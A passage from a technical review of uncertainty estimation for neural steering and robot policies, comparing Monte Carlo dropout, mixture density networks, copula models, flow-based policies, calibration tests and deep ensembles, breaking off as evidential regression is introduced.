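Foong and colleagues also tested whether the variance could choose useful training data. Each method started with five records from a naval propulsion data set, then added the record with the highest variance 50 times. With one hidden layer, dropout had a root-mean-square error of 0.69 using its own choices and 0.22 using random ones. The Gaussian process had an error of 0.04 using its own choices and 0.12 using random ones. With two to four hidden layers, dropout's choices did about as well as random ones. One reason dropout did not choose better was that its variance stayed high on clusters it had already sampled heavily, much as Osband's argument would predict. Foong and colleagues deliberately chose a data set on which they had seen such methods fail, so the result shows that the problem can matter in practice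 but not how common it is.

The theorem can apply to the last layers of a convolutional steering network, though not to the whole network. Suppose the convolution layers have no dropout and feed a single hidden layer with dropout, followed by the steering output. The variance is then convex in the features that the convolution layers produce. If a new scene's features lie between those of a dry highway and those of a wet one, its variance can't exceed the higher of the two highway variances. Such scenes may be rare, because in a space with many dimensions few new points lie between old ones.

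### Gaps and edges in two experiments

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik tested this behaviour directly in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (December 2025), the study mentioned earlier for its nearly constant dropout variance. They generated data from a sine wave added to a random quadratic curve, leaving out the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, and tested predictions both in this gap and beyond the ends of the training range. They used 15, 50 or 150 training points and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.2.

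The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15. The comparison methods were a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network with weights sampled from the posterior. Their 95% intervals widened in the gap in the training data and beyond the ends of the data, while dropout's stayed about equally wide everywhere. Raising the noise to 0.2 widened dropout's intervals, but they were still no wider in the gap than around it.

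A second experiment used a two-dimensional surface with ripples inside a central circle that contained no training data. To fit the surface equally well outside the circle, the Gaussian process needed 500 points and the dropout network 10,000. Inside the circle, the Gaussian process's variance rose. The dropout variance stayed constant even though the network's errors there were large, so it did not indicate that those predictions were unreliable.

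The random starting weights also mattered. Four runs of the one-dimensional dropout experiment had mean squared errors of 0.14, 0.32, 0.33 and 0.16, yet all had similarly flat variances. Pooling predictions from networks with different starting weights made the uncertainty rise in the gap and beyond the ends, as it did for the Bayesian methods. The rise came from disagreement between separately trained networks, as in a deep ensemble. Without dropout, the shape was even closer to that of the Bayesian methods.

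Djupskås and colleagues say that fully rejecting Monte Carlo dropout would require further experiments. They used one dropout rate for the main comparison, and their Bayesian network had a different activation function from the dropout network. A Gaussian process of this kind is also built to become less certain away from its data, so a method can differ from it without being wrong. The large errors inside the circle are therefore stronger evidence against dropout than the mismatch with the Gaussian process.

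The flat variance seems to conflict with Gal and Ghahramani's carbon dioxide example, where the uncertainty band widened at inputs far beyond the last measurement. The type of hidden unit may explain the difference. The outputs of rectified units can grow without limit as the input moves away from the data, and their contributions to the variance grow too. Hyperbolic tangent units level off, which fits the much narrower band in Gal and Ghahramani's second network. On this reading, the first network's band widened because the inputs were large, not because they were far from the data. The gap in the 2025 study contained no large inputs, so the variance did not rise there.

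### Magnitude instead of novelty

Verdoja and Kyrki's formula has a similar implication, because the variance is proportional to $\bar y^2$. A model trained to output 20 degrees would have ten times the standard deviation of one trained to output 2 degrees, regardless of how many examples each had learned from.

In small nonlinear networks trained on 32,000 noise-free examples, they again found that the uncertainty grew with the size of the output. The last layer of these networks had no bias, the constant that a layer normally adds to its output. When the last layer had a bias and the task was to predict a noisy constant, the network stored the answer in the bias and set its weights to zero, so the variance vanished despite the noise.

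A camera-based controller could therefore have high variance in a familiar place and low variance in a strange one. Bright paint on a sharp bend that the car has driven many times may strongly activate the last layers, so that dropping any of those units moves the steering angle a lot. A dirt track at dusk, with faint edges and little contrast, may activate them only weakly, and the passes would then agree closely on an angle that has little to do with the track. Pixel values have a fixed maximum, unlike the dates in the carbon dioxide example, so an unfamiliar road doesn't automatically produce larger inputs.

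A variance that merely followed the size of the steering command could still correlate with the error in a test on ordinary recordings, because sharp bends call for larger commands and often have larger errors too. An engineer can check for this by comparing variances only among images with similar predicted angles. If the variance no longer separates good predictions from bad ones, it adds little information beyond the predicted angle.

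Verdoja and Kyrki recommend limiting dropout to the inner parts of a network when its outputs vary widely, because nonlinear layers after the last dropout layer can weaken the effect. This conflicts with sampling only the last layers, which takes less computation.

### A cheap signal

Defenders of Monte Carlo dropout can recommend it even if its variance is not a true posterior variance. *Galaxy Morphology Classification* (2026) still recommends the method for its simplicity and scalability. The proton-dose paper presents its dropout network as a fast alternative to full simulation, with an uncertainty estimate included.

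Some evidence suggests that Monte Carlo dropout helps in practice. Mitros and Mac Namee (2019), in *On the Validity of Bayesian Neural Networks for Uncertainty Estimation*, compared three image classifiers with and without it on three data sets. Dropout lowered the calibration error in seven of the nine comparisons. For VGG16, a standard image network, the error fell from 0.068 to 0.042 on small colour photographs and from 0.031 to 0.016 on house numbers. The two deeper networks became slightly worse calibrated on the photographs. These figures measure the calibration of the averaged class probabilities, not whether the variance rises on unfamiliar images, so they support averaging the passes more than using the variance as a warning.

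Foong and colleagues accept that approximate Bayesian networks have given useful uncertainty estimates in a range of tasks, but they leave open how much of that usefulness comes from any resemblance to the exact posterior.

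## What happens when two different actions are both reasonable?

A controller can estimate the variance correctly and still output the wrong command. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, give the example of a car that finds an obstacle in the middle of the road. Passing on either side is fine, but a controller that averages the two actions drives straight into the obstacle.

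Suppose steering runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and half of the expert drivers steer −0.4 while the other half steer +0.4. The mean is 0, and every command lies 0.4 from it, so the variance is 0.16. The best-fitting Gaussian peaks at 0, a command that no expert gave, with a density of about 1.0 there and about 0.6 at −0.4 and +0.4.

A standard deviation of 0.4 would probably trigger any sensible threshold. Slowing down gives the car more time, but it still heads for the obstacle. The same Gaussian would also fit experts whose commands scatter around 0 on a rough road, where driving straight is correct. A single mean and variance can't distinguish the two situations.

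Dropout may not reveal the problem. Each thinned network is trained with the same squared error, so each pass returns a command near 0 and the passes can differ very little. Nearly all of the 0.16 has to come from a predicted variance. A steering network that relies on dropout alone, such as Amini and colleagues', could therefore report low uncertainty while steering into the obstacle.

### Steering as a choice among classes

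One remedy is to divide the steering range into classes and train the network to give each class a probability. The probabilities can then have one peak on the left and another on the right, and the car follows the most likely class instead of the mean.

In their 2018 simulator study, Michelmore and colleagues compared this design, using 200 classes, with an ordinary steering network. The ordinary network crashed about twice per lap, while the 200-class network averaged at most one crash per lap and drove more smoothly. It picked the right class for only 67% of the test images, but many of its mistakes were only a few classes off. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from places with two good options.

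Following the most likely class can fail when the two peaks are almost equal. If left has 51% of the probability in one frame and right has 51% in the next, the car alternates between them and drives roughly straight. The controller therefore also needs a way to keep to its choice.

With classes, the passes of Monte Carlo dropout support three measures of uncertainty. Write $p_t(c)$ for the probability of class $c$ in pass $t$, and $\bar p(c)$ for its average over $T$ passes. The variation ratio is the share of passes whose top class differs from the most common top class. If the most common one wins $f$ passes,

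$$\text{variation ratio} = 1-\frac{f}{T}.$$

Predictive entropy measures how widely the averaged probabilities spread over the classes:

$$H = -\sum_c \bar p(c)\log \bar p(c).$$

Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the single passes, leaving only the part that comes from disagreement between them:

$$I = H + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_c p_t(c)\log p_t(c).$$

The table shows two passes and two classes, with natural logarithms.

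| Situation | Left and right, pass 1 | Left and right, pass 2 | Variation ratio | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clear choice | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0 | 0.325 | 0 |
| Two good options | 0.51, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.0002 |
| Passes disagree | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.368 |

Variation ratio and entropy can be the same whether every dropout pass splits its probability between two good actions or the passes disagree about which action to take. Only mutual information separates these cases, which may be part of why Michelmore and colleagues found it the most promising of the three measures for predicting crashes. However, mutual information is zero whenever the passes all agree, even on an unfamiliar road.

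The 2019 paper also defines a measure called decision confidence, the probability that a network drawn at random gives a command close to the chosen one. If half of the sampled networks steer −0.4 and half steer +0.4, the confidence in −0.4 is 50% and the confidence in 0 is zero. Michelmore and colleagues point out that the measure can therefore detect both a large variance and several peaks. But if every sampled network has learned to average the experts' commands, they all return about 0, and the confidence in driving straight at the obstacle is close to 100%.

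### Mixture density networks

A mixture density network keeps steering continuous and predicts several Gaussians, called components, for each image:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\pi_j(x)\,\mathcal N\bigl(y;\mu_j(x),\sigma_j^2(x)\bigr),$$

where the weights $\pi_j$ add up to one. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this density at the expert's command. For the obstacle, two components with weights of 0.5, means of −0.4 and +0.4 and standard deviations of 0.02 would fit well. The density at each expert command is then about 10, compared with 0.6 for the single Gaussian, and practically zero straight ahead.

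The mean of the mixture is still 0, so the controller has to pick a component. Choosing the component with the largest weight and choosing the one with the highest peak density can send the car to different sides. For example, a component with a weight of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has a peak density of 1.2, while one with a weight of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.02 has a peak density of 8.

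Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty-Aware Learning from Demonstration Using Mixture Density Networks with Sampling-Free Variance Modeling*, split the mixture's variance into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)=\underbrace{\sum_j\pi_j\sigma_j^2}_{\text{within components}}+\underbrace{\sum_j\pi_j(\mu_j-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{between components}},$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the mean of the whole mixture. In the obstacle example, the parts are 0.0004 and 0.16. Computing them takes a single pass. In Choi and colleagues' tests this took 48 milliseconds, against 1,209 for a dropout network with 50 passes.

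Choi and colleagues interpret the within-component part as aleatoric uncertainty and the between-component part as epistemic. That interpretation fails for the obstacle, where the components differ because the experts differ, and more data would not reduce the difference. The same difficulty appears in their artificial examples, in which they removed the data from one quarter of the input range, added heavy noise there, or mixed data from a function and its negative to imitate a choice between left and right.

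| Cause of the uncertainty | Within components | Between components |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy noise | High | High or low |
| Missing data | High | High |
| Two valid outputs | Low | High |

The between-component variance was high both where data were missing and where two outputs were valid, so only the within-component variance distinguished the two cases. Elsewhere in the paper, Choi and colleagues describe a choice of steering angles as having high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty, the reverse of this result. The distinction may also not hold for other networks, because training constrains neither variance where there are no data.

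Choi and colleagues then tested heading control with recorded traffic from US Highway 101. A simulated car travelled at 90 km/h among the recorded cars, using its position in the lane and the distances to its neighbours instead of a camera. A network trained on squared error collided or left the road in 28.3% of runs, a single-Gaussian network in 15.1%, and one with ten components in 7.5%. With 30% of the other cars removed, the figures were 41.9%, 25.6% and 3.5%. These percentages would fit 53 runs in the first test and 86 in the second, so the number of crashes was probably modest, but the networks ranked in the same order both times. Handing control to a rule-based controller when the between-component variance was high eliminated the remaining collisions.

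### A copula model of steering

Hoffmann and Klein (2023), in *Marginally Calibrated Response Distributions for End-to-End Learning in Autonomous Driving*, start from the distribution of steering angles over all training images. Their model uses a copula, a function that describes how variables depend on one another separately from the distribution of each. It works in five steps:

1. Estimate the overall density $p_Y$ of the steering angles and the corresponding cumulative distribution $F_Y$.
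2. Replace each angle $y$ with $z=\Phi^{-1}(F_Y(y))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard Gaussian. The transformed angles then follow a standard Gaussian.
3. Train a PilotNet-style network to predict $z$, and keep the ten values that enter its last layer.
4. Fit a Bayesian linear regression to these ten values, which gives a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each image.
5. Transform the result back into a density over steering angles.

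With $\varphi$ for the standard Gaussian density, the result is

$$p(y\mid x)=p_Y(y)\,\frac{\varphi\bigl((z-m)/s\bigr)}{s\,\varphi(z)}.$$

The data came from comma2k19, a collection of more than 33 hours of driving on California highways. Hoffmann and Klein manually removed lane changes and erratic driving from a fifth of it, leaving 43,736 images for training and 10,472 for validation. They used 1,000 passes for the dropout network and 50 components for the mixture density network.

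| Method | Mean absolute error | Predictions within 0.5° |
|---|---|---|
| Always steer straight | 2.16° | 33.1% |
| Ordinary network | 1.42° | 29.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.41° | 29.4% |
| Mixture density network | 1.36° | 30.4% |
| Copula model (best version) | 1.29° | 33.5% |

The copula model had the lowest average error, but always steering straight was within half a degree almost as often. Highway data contain few difficult decisions, so they are a weak test of whether a model can represent more than one reasonable action.

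The copula model's densities, averaged over all validation images, best matched the actual distribution of steering angles. Hoffmann and Klein call this marginal calibration. It is a weak test, since a model that returned the overall distribution for every image would also pass. The mixture density network's variance followed the size of its errors most closely, while dropout's variance had almost no relation to the size of its own errors.

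Dropout's intervals were also unreliable, which Hoffmann and Klein attribute to using only 1,000 passes. That explanation is doubtful, because the sampling error of the variance is only about 4.5% with that many passes. A poorly chosen dropout rate or noise variance seems a more likely cause.

One training image showed a fork where the car could keep straight or turn right. The copula model gave some probability to both options, while the dropout and mixture density networks predicted distributions with almost a single peak. Hoffmann and Klein conclude that those two networks have a limited understanding of the fork.

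A single image is little evidence, and the second option may have a simpler explanation. The fraction in the formula has only one peak, so any other peak must come from the overall density $p_Y$. On highways, $p_Y$ has a tall, narrow peak around straight ahead, which was one of the two options at the fork. In the obstacle example, the average $z$ would be 0 if left and right turns are equally common overall. The fraction and $p_Y$ would then both be highest at 0, so the copula model would also assign the highest density to driving into the obstacle.

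The model also isn't designed for unfamiliar roads, because the distribution of training angles influences every prediction.

### Why averaging controllers fails

A vehicle with several controllers could combine their commands, weighting each by the inverse of its variance:

$$\mu=\frac{\sum_i\mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i1/\sigma_i^2},\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{\sum_i1/\sigma_i^2}.$$

Combining the controllers' commands works when they are independent, noisy estimates of one correct command. Suppose one controller steers −0.4 to pass an obstacle on the left and the other steers +0.4 to pass it on the right, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The combined command is 0, which steers the car into the obstacle, and its standard deviation is 0.07, lower than either controller's.

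Treating the two controllers as a mixture would give a variance of 0.17 and reveal the conflict, but the mean would still be 0. Lee and colleagues' small car instead followed the network with the lowest variance. Picking one controller this way avoids the problem only if that controller hasn't already averaged left and right during training.

### Policies that generate whole sequences

Many recent robot policies output a block of future actions, called an action chunk, instead of a single command. Some are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction. Diffusion and flow-matching policies start with random numbers and turn them into an action chunk in several small steps. In flow matching, the network predicts a velocity $u$ at each step:

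$$x_{i+1}=x_i+\Delta t\,u(x_i,t_i).$$

Different starting numbers can lead to different chunks, so the same policy can pass the obstacle on the left in one sample and on the right in another. Each sample is a complete plan, and the policy does not average them.

*Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports that standard diffusion policies can still lose some of the demonstrated behaviours during training, even when the data contain them in equal numbers. It also reports that a faster, distilled policy showed less variety when pushing a T-shaped block. A policy that always passes on the left would produce similar samples and appear certain, which becomes a problem when something blocks the left side.

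Dropout is still used in work on driving systems, though less often for live control. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses dropout and deep ensembles to predict whole trajectories, and represents position uncertainty with a two-by-two covariance matrix. A covariance matrix has the same limitation as a single variance, since if a car may change lanes to either side, its average position is in the middle lane. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* computes mutual information over actions, but only to create training rewards.

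*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses dropout to weight errors on recorded driving so that they better predict driving performance. Replacing dropout with an ensemble raised the correlation between the weighted errors and driving performance from 0.69 to 0.80, but dropout is more efficient for larger models.

*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that many large pretrained policies were not trained with dropout, so switching it on at run time is not straightforward. *ELLIPSE* (2026), which predicts waypoints for robots, describes repeated passes as too slow for real-time use and estimates both kinds of uncertainty in one pass. *Mimir* (2025), a diffusion planner for driving, notes that ensembles require training several models.

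### Several good options or ignorance?

For a policy that generates samples, two experiments separate the causes of spread in its actions. The first changes the random starting numbers while keeping the weights fixed, which shows how many options the policy has. The second changes the weights while keeping the starting numbers fixed, which shows how much the policy depends on details that the training data did not determine.

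Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) developed a measure for the second kind of spread in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*. They fine-tune two copies of a policy on the same data in different random orders. One copy generates an action chunk, and at each step both copies predict a velocity from the same partly finished chunk. The score is the sum of the squared differences between these velocities, with later steps weighted more heavily. Two copies that had learned the same choice between left and right would ideally predict the same velocities, so the score would be zero. The difference between their finished chunks, however, could be large whenever one copy happened to go left and the other right.

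Römer and colleagues tested whether tasks with higher uncertainty had lower success rates, using a measure of agreement that equals 1 for a perfect ranking. Across three robot policies, velocity disagreement scored between 0.44 and 0.71. The entropy of the action chunks, which combines the spread across good options with the policy's ignorance, scored between −0.29 and 0.31. The robots did manipulation tasks, such as moving household objects, so the result still needs testing on driving.

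Velocity disagreement also identified failures with a balanced accuracy of 72%, compared with 61% for entropy and 50% for guessing. On a real robot arm, using two copies of the policy added 89 milliseconds to each decision. Adding random noise to the weights of a single policy, instead of training a second copy, added only 29 milliseconds but lowered the accuracy from 73% to 68%.

*Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids training a second copy of the policy by fitting a Gaussian to the plausible weights of its last layer. It shows that an earlier method, BayesDiff, underestimates the resulting uncertainty because it treats the weights as if they changed independently at every step. With $T$ steps of size $1/T$, the effects of independent changes largely cancel, and the variance shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. A real policy uses the same weights at every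 step, so their effects add up. On three robot tasks, BayesDiff recovered 6% to 23% of the correct variance, while the new method came within 0.2% of it.

Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues gave a policy increasingly vague instructions without changing the images. After they added the policy's image and language features to its last layer, most of the estimates of epistemic uncertainty rose as the instructions became vaguer. A vague instruction can leave the policy a choice between several tasks, but it may also be unlike the instructions in the training data. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

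Other detectors use signals that are easier to compute. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses two separate scores, one for how unfamiliar an observation is and one for the entropy of the action chunks. For the first score, a network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network, and a large mismatch marks an observation as unfamiliar. High entropy with a low mismatch would suggest several options in a familiar scene.

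*ActProbe* (2026) measures only the size of each action chunk and its consistency with the previous one, which should detect a policy that keeps switching between left and right. It needs no extra samples, and on unseen tasks it improved early failure detection by 9% over the methods it was compared with.

Speed is still an obstacle to using the more elaborate estimates on a vehicle. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues timed seven methods that work on an already trained policy, none of them dropout. Even the fastest took half a second per decision on an NVIDIA A100 processor, during which a car at 30 metres per second would travel 15 metres.

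## How closely does the variance follow the real steering error?

Variance estimates from any method need to be checked against real steering errors. Researchers can calculate the network's error in each frame from the expert's recorded angle, but the recording contains no true variance to compare with the estimate. A single error is weak evidence, since an error of 0.1 degrees is quite possible when the standard deviation is 5 degrees. Researchers therefore test variances over many frames, mostly in four ways.

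### Four tests and what they miss

The negative log-likelihood is the heteroscedastic loss calculated on test frames. For each frame it is $r^2/2\sigma^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2$, where $r$ is the steering error and $\sigma^2$ is the predicted variance. Some papers add the constant $\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi$. The average over frames is lowest when the predicted mean and variance are both right, but this one number combines the accuracy of the steering, the size of the variance and how well the variance ranks the frames by error.

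Controllers A and B from the invented example in the first section can be scored by treating their typical errors as the actual errors on four frames. Controller A, whose standard deviations are perfectly ranked but ten times too small, scores 48.3. Controller B, which assigns every frame a standard deviation of 4.3 degrees, scores 1.96. Multiplying A's standard deviations by ten would lower its score to 1.12, better than B's, but a reader couldn't tell from the 48.3 alone that the fix is so simple. The score also depends on the unit: the same predictions score about 4 lower in radians than in degrees, so values from two papers are comparable only if both use the same steering scale.

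Interval coverage is the share of frames in which the expert's steering angle falls inside the predicted interval. Suppose a network estimates a standard deviation of 1 degree for each of ten frames, and its errors are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.6, 2.1 and 3.0 degrees.

| Interval | Reaches to either side | Frames inside | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67° | 3 | 30% |
| 80% | 1.28° | 6 | 60% |
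| 95% | 1.96° | 8 | 80% |

All three intervals contain too few of the angles, so the network looks overconfident. A calibration error combines these gaps into one number. *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components* (Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues, 2020) describes one version, the weighted sum of the squared differences between expected and observed shares. With every weight set to 1, the example gives $0.04+0.04+0.0225 \approx 0.10$.

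Ten frames are too few to judge calibration, though. Even a perfectly calibrated network would get six or fewer of ten angles inside its 80% intervals about 12% of the time. Real recordings have thousands of frames, but neighbouring frames have similar errors, so each adds less evidence than an independent frame would.

Coverage can also be high simply because the intervals are wide. An interval that spans the whole steering range contains every angle, which is why Chavare reports interval width alongside coverage. Coverage also pools easy and hard frames, so a constant variance of about the right size can still give good coverage.

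Rank correlation measures, from −1 to 1, how well the order of the frames by variance agrees with their order by size of error. It ignores scale, so controller A would score 1. On real data even a perfect variance scores well below 1, because each error is partly random. If half the frames have a true standard deviation of 1 degree and the other half 2 degrees, and the network predicts exactly these values, the rank correlation is about 0.35. A low correlation can therefore mean that the variance is poor or that the frames are all about equally hard.

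The fourth test discards the frames with the highest variance, a few at a time, and recalculates the error of the rest. Discarding the dirt-track frame lowers controller A's root-mean-square error from 4.3 to 1.8 degrees. Researchers often compare the resulting curve with the best possible one, obtained by discarding the frames with the largest errors first. This test is the closest of the four to a handover, but it too depends only on the order of the variances. A variance that merely follows the steering angle can also score better than it should, since discarding the sharpest bends would lower the error as well.

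### Amini and colleagues' measure

Amini and colleagues used a measure of their own in 2018. They had fitted a Toyota Prius with sensors and computers and collected more than 7 hours of driving on many kinds of road, in different weather and at different times of day. They trained one network with element-wise dropout and one with spatial dropout, which deletes whole feature maps, and calculated a "mean uncertainty error" for each, based on the ratio

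$$\frac{y-\mathbb{E}(y\mid x)}{\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)} .$$

The measure is meant to penalise large errors that come with a small variance, so lower scores are better. Element-wise dropout scored 2.67 and spatial dropout 1.74. The printed formula has no absolute value, so errors to the left would cancel errors to the right. The reported scores presumably use the absolute error.

The larger problem is that the ratio divides the size of the error by the variance instead of the standard deviation, so its value depends on the unit of length. The network predicts the inverse of the turning radius, so if the radius is in metres, the error is in 1/m, the variance is in 1/m² and the ratio is in metres. The same network would score 3.3 times as high in feet. The ratio also has no target value, so neither 2.67 nor 1.74 indicates whether a variance is the right size. Dividing by the standard deviation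 would give a unitless number, which would average about 0.8 for a calibrated Gaussian.

The two scores can still be compared with each other, but larger variances improve them considerably. If both networks made identical errors, a 24% larger standard deviation would lower the score from 2.67 to 1.74. Amini and colleagues describe spatial dropout's estimates as tighter and its fit as better, which would suggest smaller errors instead. But they don't give the two networks' average error and average variance, or describe the recordings used to compute the scores (the 7 hours were training data).

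Amini and colleagues also found that the variance rose on tighter turns, where they had less training data, and they attributed the rise to the scarcity of data. But tighter turns also need larger outputs, and larger outputs alone can raise dropout variance, as in Verdoja and Kyrki's experiments. A plot of variance against turning command can't separate the two explanations.

### Adding sensor noise to dropout

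Loquercio, Segu and Scaramuzza (2019) scored several methods on the same steering task in *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*. Their own method computes aleatoric uncertainty from the camera's known noise instead of learning it. It treats each pixel as a Gaussian centred on the measured brightness, with a variance that the engineer measures or takes from the camera's specifications. They set this variance to 2 grey levels for the steering test.

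The method then carries a mean and a variance through every layer, a technique called assumed density filtering. When a unit adds up its inputs with weights $w_j$ and a bias $b$, the new values are

$$\mu' = \sum_j w_j\mu_j + b, \qquad v' = \sum_j w_j^2 v_j .$$

A rectified linear unit replaces negative values with zero, so a Gaussian input does not stay Gaussian. The method approximates the output with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. For example, an input with mean 0 and variance 1 gives an output with mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. At the last layer, the mean is the steering command and the variance is the part of its uncertainty that comes from camera noise.

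These formulas treat the units in a layer as independent, although neighbouring units depend on many of the same pixels. If two units carry the same noise with variance 1, their sum has variance 4 and their difference has variance 0, but the method gives 2 for both. The size of the effect on steering depends on the network.

Loquercio and colleagues add epistemic uncertainty by running 20 such passes with different dropout masks and combining them by the law of total variance, as Kendall and Gal do. The dropout part of the variance now also depends on the camera noise, so it can be high for a noisy picture of a familiar road. They argue that it should depend on this noise.

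They also suggest why dropout variance might be low on familiar roads. A large network develops redundant ways to represent the images it has trained on most, so switching off some units changes its output little, but it has no such redundancy for rare images. The idea is plausible, but they don't test it directly.

An aleatoric variance computed from a preset level of sensor noise covers less than the one the heteroscedastic loss estimates. If some drivers cut a bend and others don't, the images can still be clean, and the method then adds no variance for the disagreement. An engineer can, however, raise the noise setting when conditions get worse. Arnez and colleagues point out that a learned variance may be wrong when the noise exceeds anything in the training data.

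The method also works on a network that is already trained. Loquercio and colleagues trained DroNet, a network from earlier work on drones, on Udacity's recorded driving with squared error and with dropout off. They then switched dropout on, tried 20 dropout rates and chose the one with the lowest negative log-likelihood. The table gives their results. Lower values are better in both numeric columns.

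| Method | Needs retraining | Root-mean-square error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout (Gal and Ghahramani) | Yes | 0.09 | −0.72 |
| Sensor noise, fixed weights (Gast and Roth) | Yes | 0.10 | −0.89 |
| Dropout and learned variance (Kendall and Gal) | Yes | 0.11 | −1.1 |
| Dropout and sensor noise (Loquercio and colleagues) | No | 0.09 | −1.0 |

In their summary, Loquercio and colleagues report gains of up to 23% over earlier methods, but that figure is for predicting object motion in video. On steering, Kendall and Gal's combination had the best likelihood, but its steering error was about a fifth higher than that of the networks trained on squared error. Loquercio and colleagues attribute the higher error to the changed loss and architecture. This suggests that learning a variance can make the predicted angles worse, a possibility that Cervera and colleagues' later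 experiment left open.

None of the methods was compared with a constant variance, but the table contains enough information to estimate how one would score. A constant variance equal to the mean squared error would score $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(\text{MSE})+\tfrac{1}{2}$, plus 0.92 if the published scores include the constant $\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi$. For a root mean squared error of 0.09, this gives −1.91 without the constant and −0.99 with it.

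The formula in the paper omits the constant. If the scores omit it too, a fixed variance would have beaten every method in the table. If the scores include it, a fixed variance would still have beaten dropout alone (−0.99 against −0.72) and roughly tied with Loquercio and colleagues' method. Only Kendall and Gal's combination would have clearly beaten it, scoring −1.1 against −0.79 for a fixed variance based on that method's higher error. These estimates rely on rounded errors, assume that both columns use the same steering scale, and take the fixed variance from the test errors, which favours it slightly. Even so, the table is weak evidence that the variances from sensor noise and dropout changed usefully from image to image.

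The likelihood improved with more passes and then levelled off. Twenty passes were enough for good estimates at about 10 frames a second.

All the steering results come from recorded driving, so the network's commands never moved the car. Loquercio and colleagues ran one test in which a network's output did affect the vehicle's motion, using a simulated quadrotor. A small network corrected the flight model for effects such as air drag, and the controller ignored the correction whenever its uncertainty exceeded five times the average on held-out data. This reduced the tracking error from 0.255 to 0.234 on a figure-of-eight course that was not in the training data, but only from 0.086 to 0.084 on a circular course.

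### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble replaces the dropout passes with several separately trained networks. The networks have the same design but start from different random weights, and usually receive the training images in different orders. At run time, every network processes the image. If each predicts a mean and a variance, the total variance is again the variance of the means plus the average of the predicted variances.

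Dropout passes disagree because they use different thinned copies of a single trained network, while ensemble members can disagree because they have learned different solutions that fit the recordings about equally well. Nothing in training makes those solutions agree on a road unlike the recordings, which is probably why Djupskås and colleagues' pooled networks became less certain in the gap. Members can still agree on the wrong angle, for example if they all trained on the same wrongly labelled frames.

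An ensemble of five networks needs only five forward passes per frame, fewer than most dropout controllers use. The same networks process every frame, so the estimate doesn't have the frame-to-frame noise that dropout adds by sampling new masks. But training time and memory grow in proportion to the number of networks, and five give only a rough estimate of the variance.

In their 2020 survey of driving tasks, Arnez and colleagues call deep ensembles a gold standard. They rate ensembles' calibration as good and dropout's as fair, before any correction. Much of the support comes from perception, where ensembles were more accurate and better calibrated than dropout at estimating depth and labelling pixels.

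For steering, the survey relies on Hubschneider, Hutmacher and Zöllner (2019), *Calibrating Uncertainty Models for Steering Angle Estimation*. According to Arnez and colleagues, its calibration plots show dropout doing better than mixture density networks and bootstrap ensembles, both of which were overconfident. A bootstrap ensemble trains each member on a different random sample of the data. In a version that needs less computation, the members share their convolution layers and differ only in the last ones. Sharing layers limits how much their predictions can differ, which could explain some of the overconfidence.

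In the 2021 preprint of their study of recorded highway driving, Hoffmann and Klein found the reverse: the mixture density network's intervals had nearly the right coverage, but dropout's did not. The dropout rate may explain the conflict, because Hoffmann and Klein took their rates from Michelmore and colleagues' simulator network instead of tuning them on the highway data. A coverage result for dropout therefore applies only to the network and dropout rate tested.

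A wrong scale can't explain why dropout's variance showed no link to its error. Hoffmann and Klein tested for the link by raising a variance threshold and plotting the mean squared error of all frames below it, and rescaling the variance would not change the order in which frames are included. Dropout predicted the angles about as well as the ordinary network, with a mean squared error of 6.35 against 6.43, and had the largest share of predictions within six degrees. Some frames had much larger errors than others. The mean absolute error was 1.41 degrees and the root-mean-square error about 2.5, a ratio of 0.56, whereas errors from a single Gaussian would give 0.80. A good variance could therefore probably have identified some hard frames.

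A flat curve doesn't establish Hoffmann and Klein's conclusion that the dropout network is overconfident, because variances that were all far too large would produce the same curve. Their copula model shows that good coverage doesn't guarantee good ranking. The version with the simpler of two priors had the most accurate intervals of any method, but its variance was almost unrelated to its error, much like that of controller B.

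They looked at one unfamiliar lane pattern too, and there every method, including dropout, gave a suitably wide distribution. It was a single image.

More recent comparisons don't always favour ensembles. Chavare also trained an ensemble of ten networks on the bumper-beam crashes. Its bands of two standard deviations contained the true displacement less than half the time, while the bands from dropout with learned rates always contained it. This shows that disagreement between networks can be much smaller than their error. The result may not carry over to steering, because neither band included a predicted noise variance and there were only five test crashes.

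### Evidential regression

Evidential regression aims to obtain both variances from a single pass of a single network. Instead of one mean and one variance, the network outputs a distribution over possible means and variances, called the Normal–Inverse-Gamma distribution. It has four parameters, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the estimates follow directly from them:

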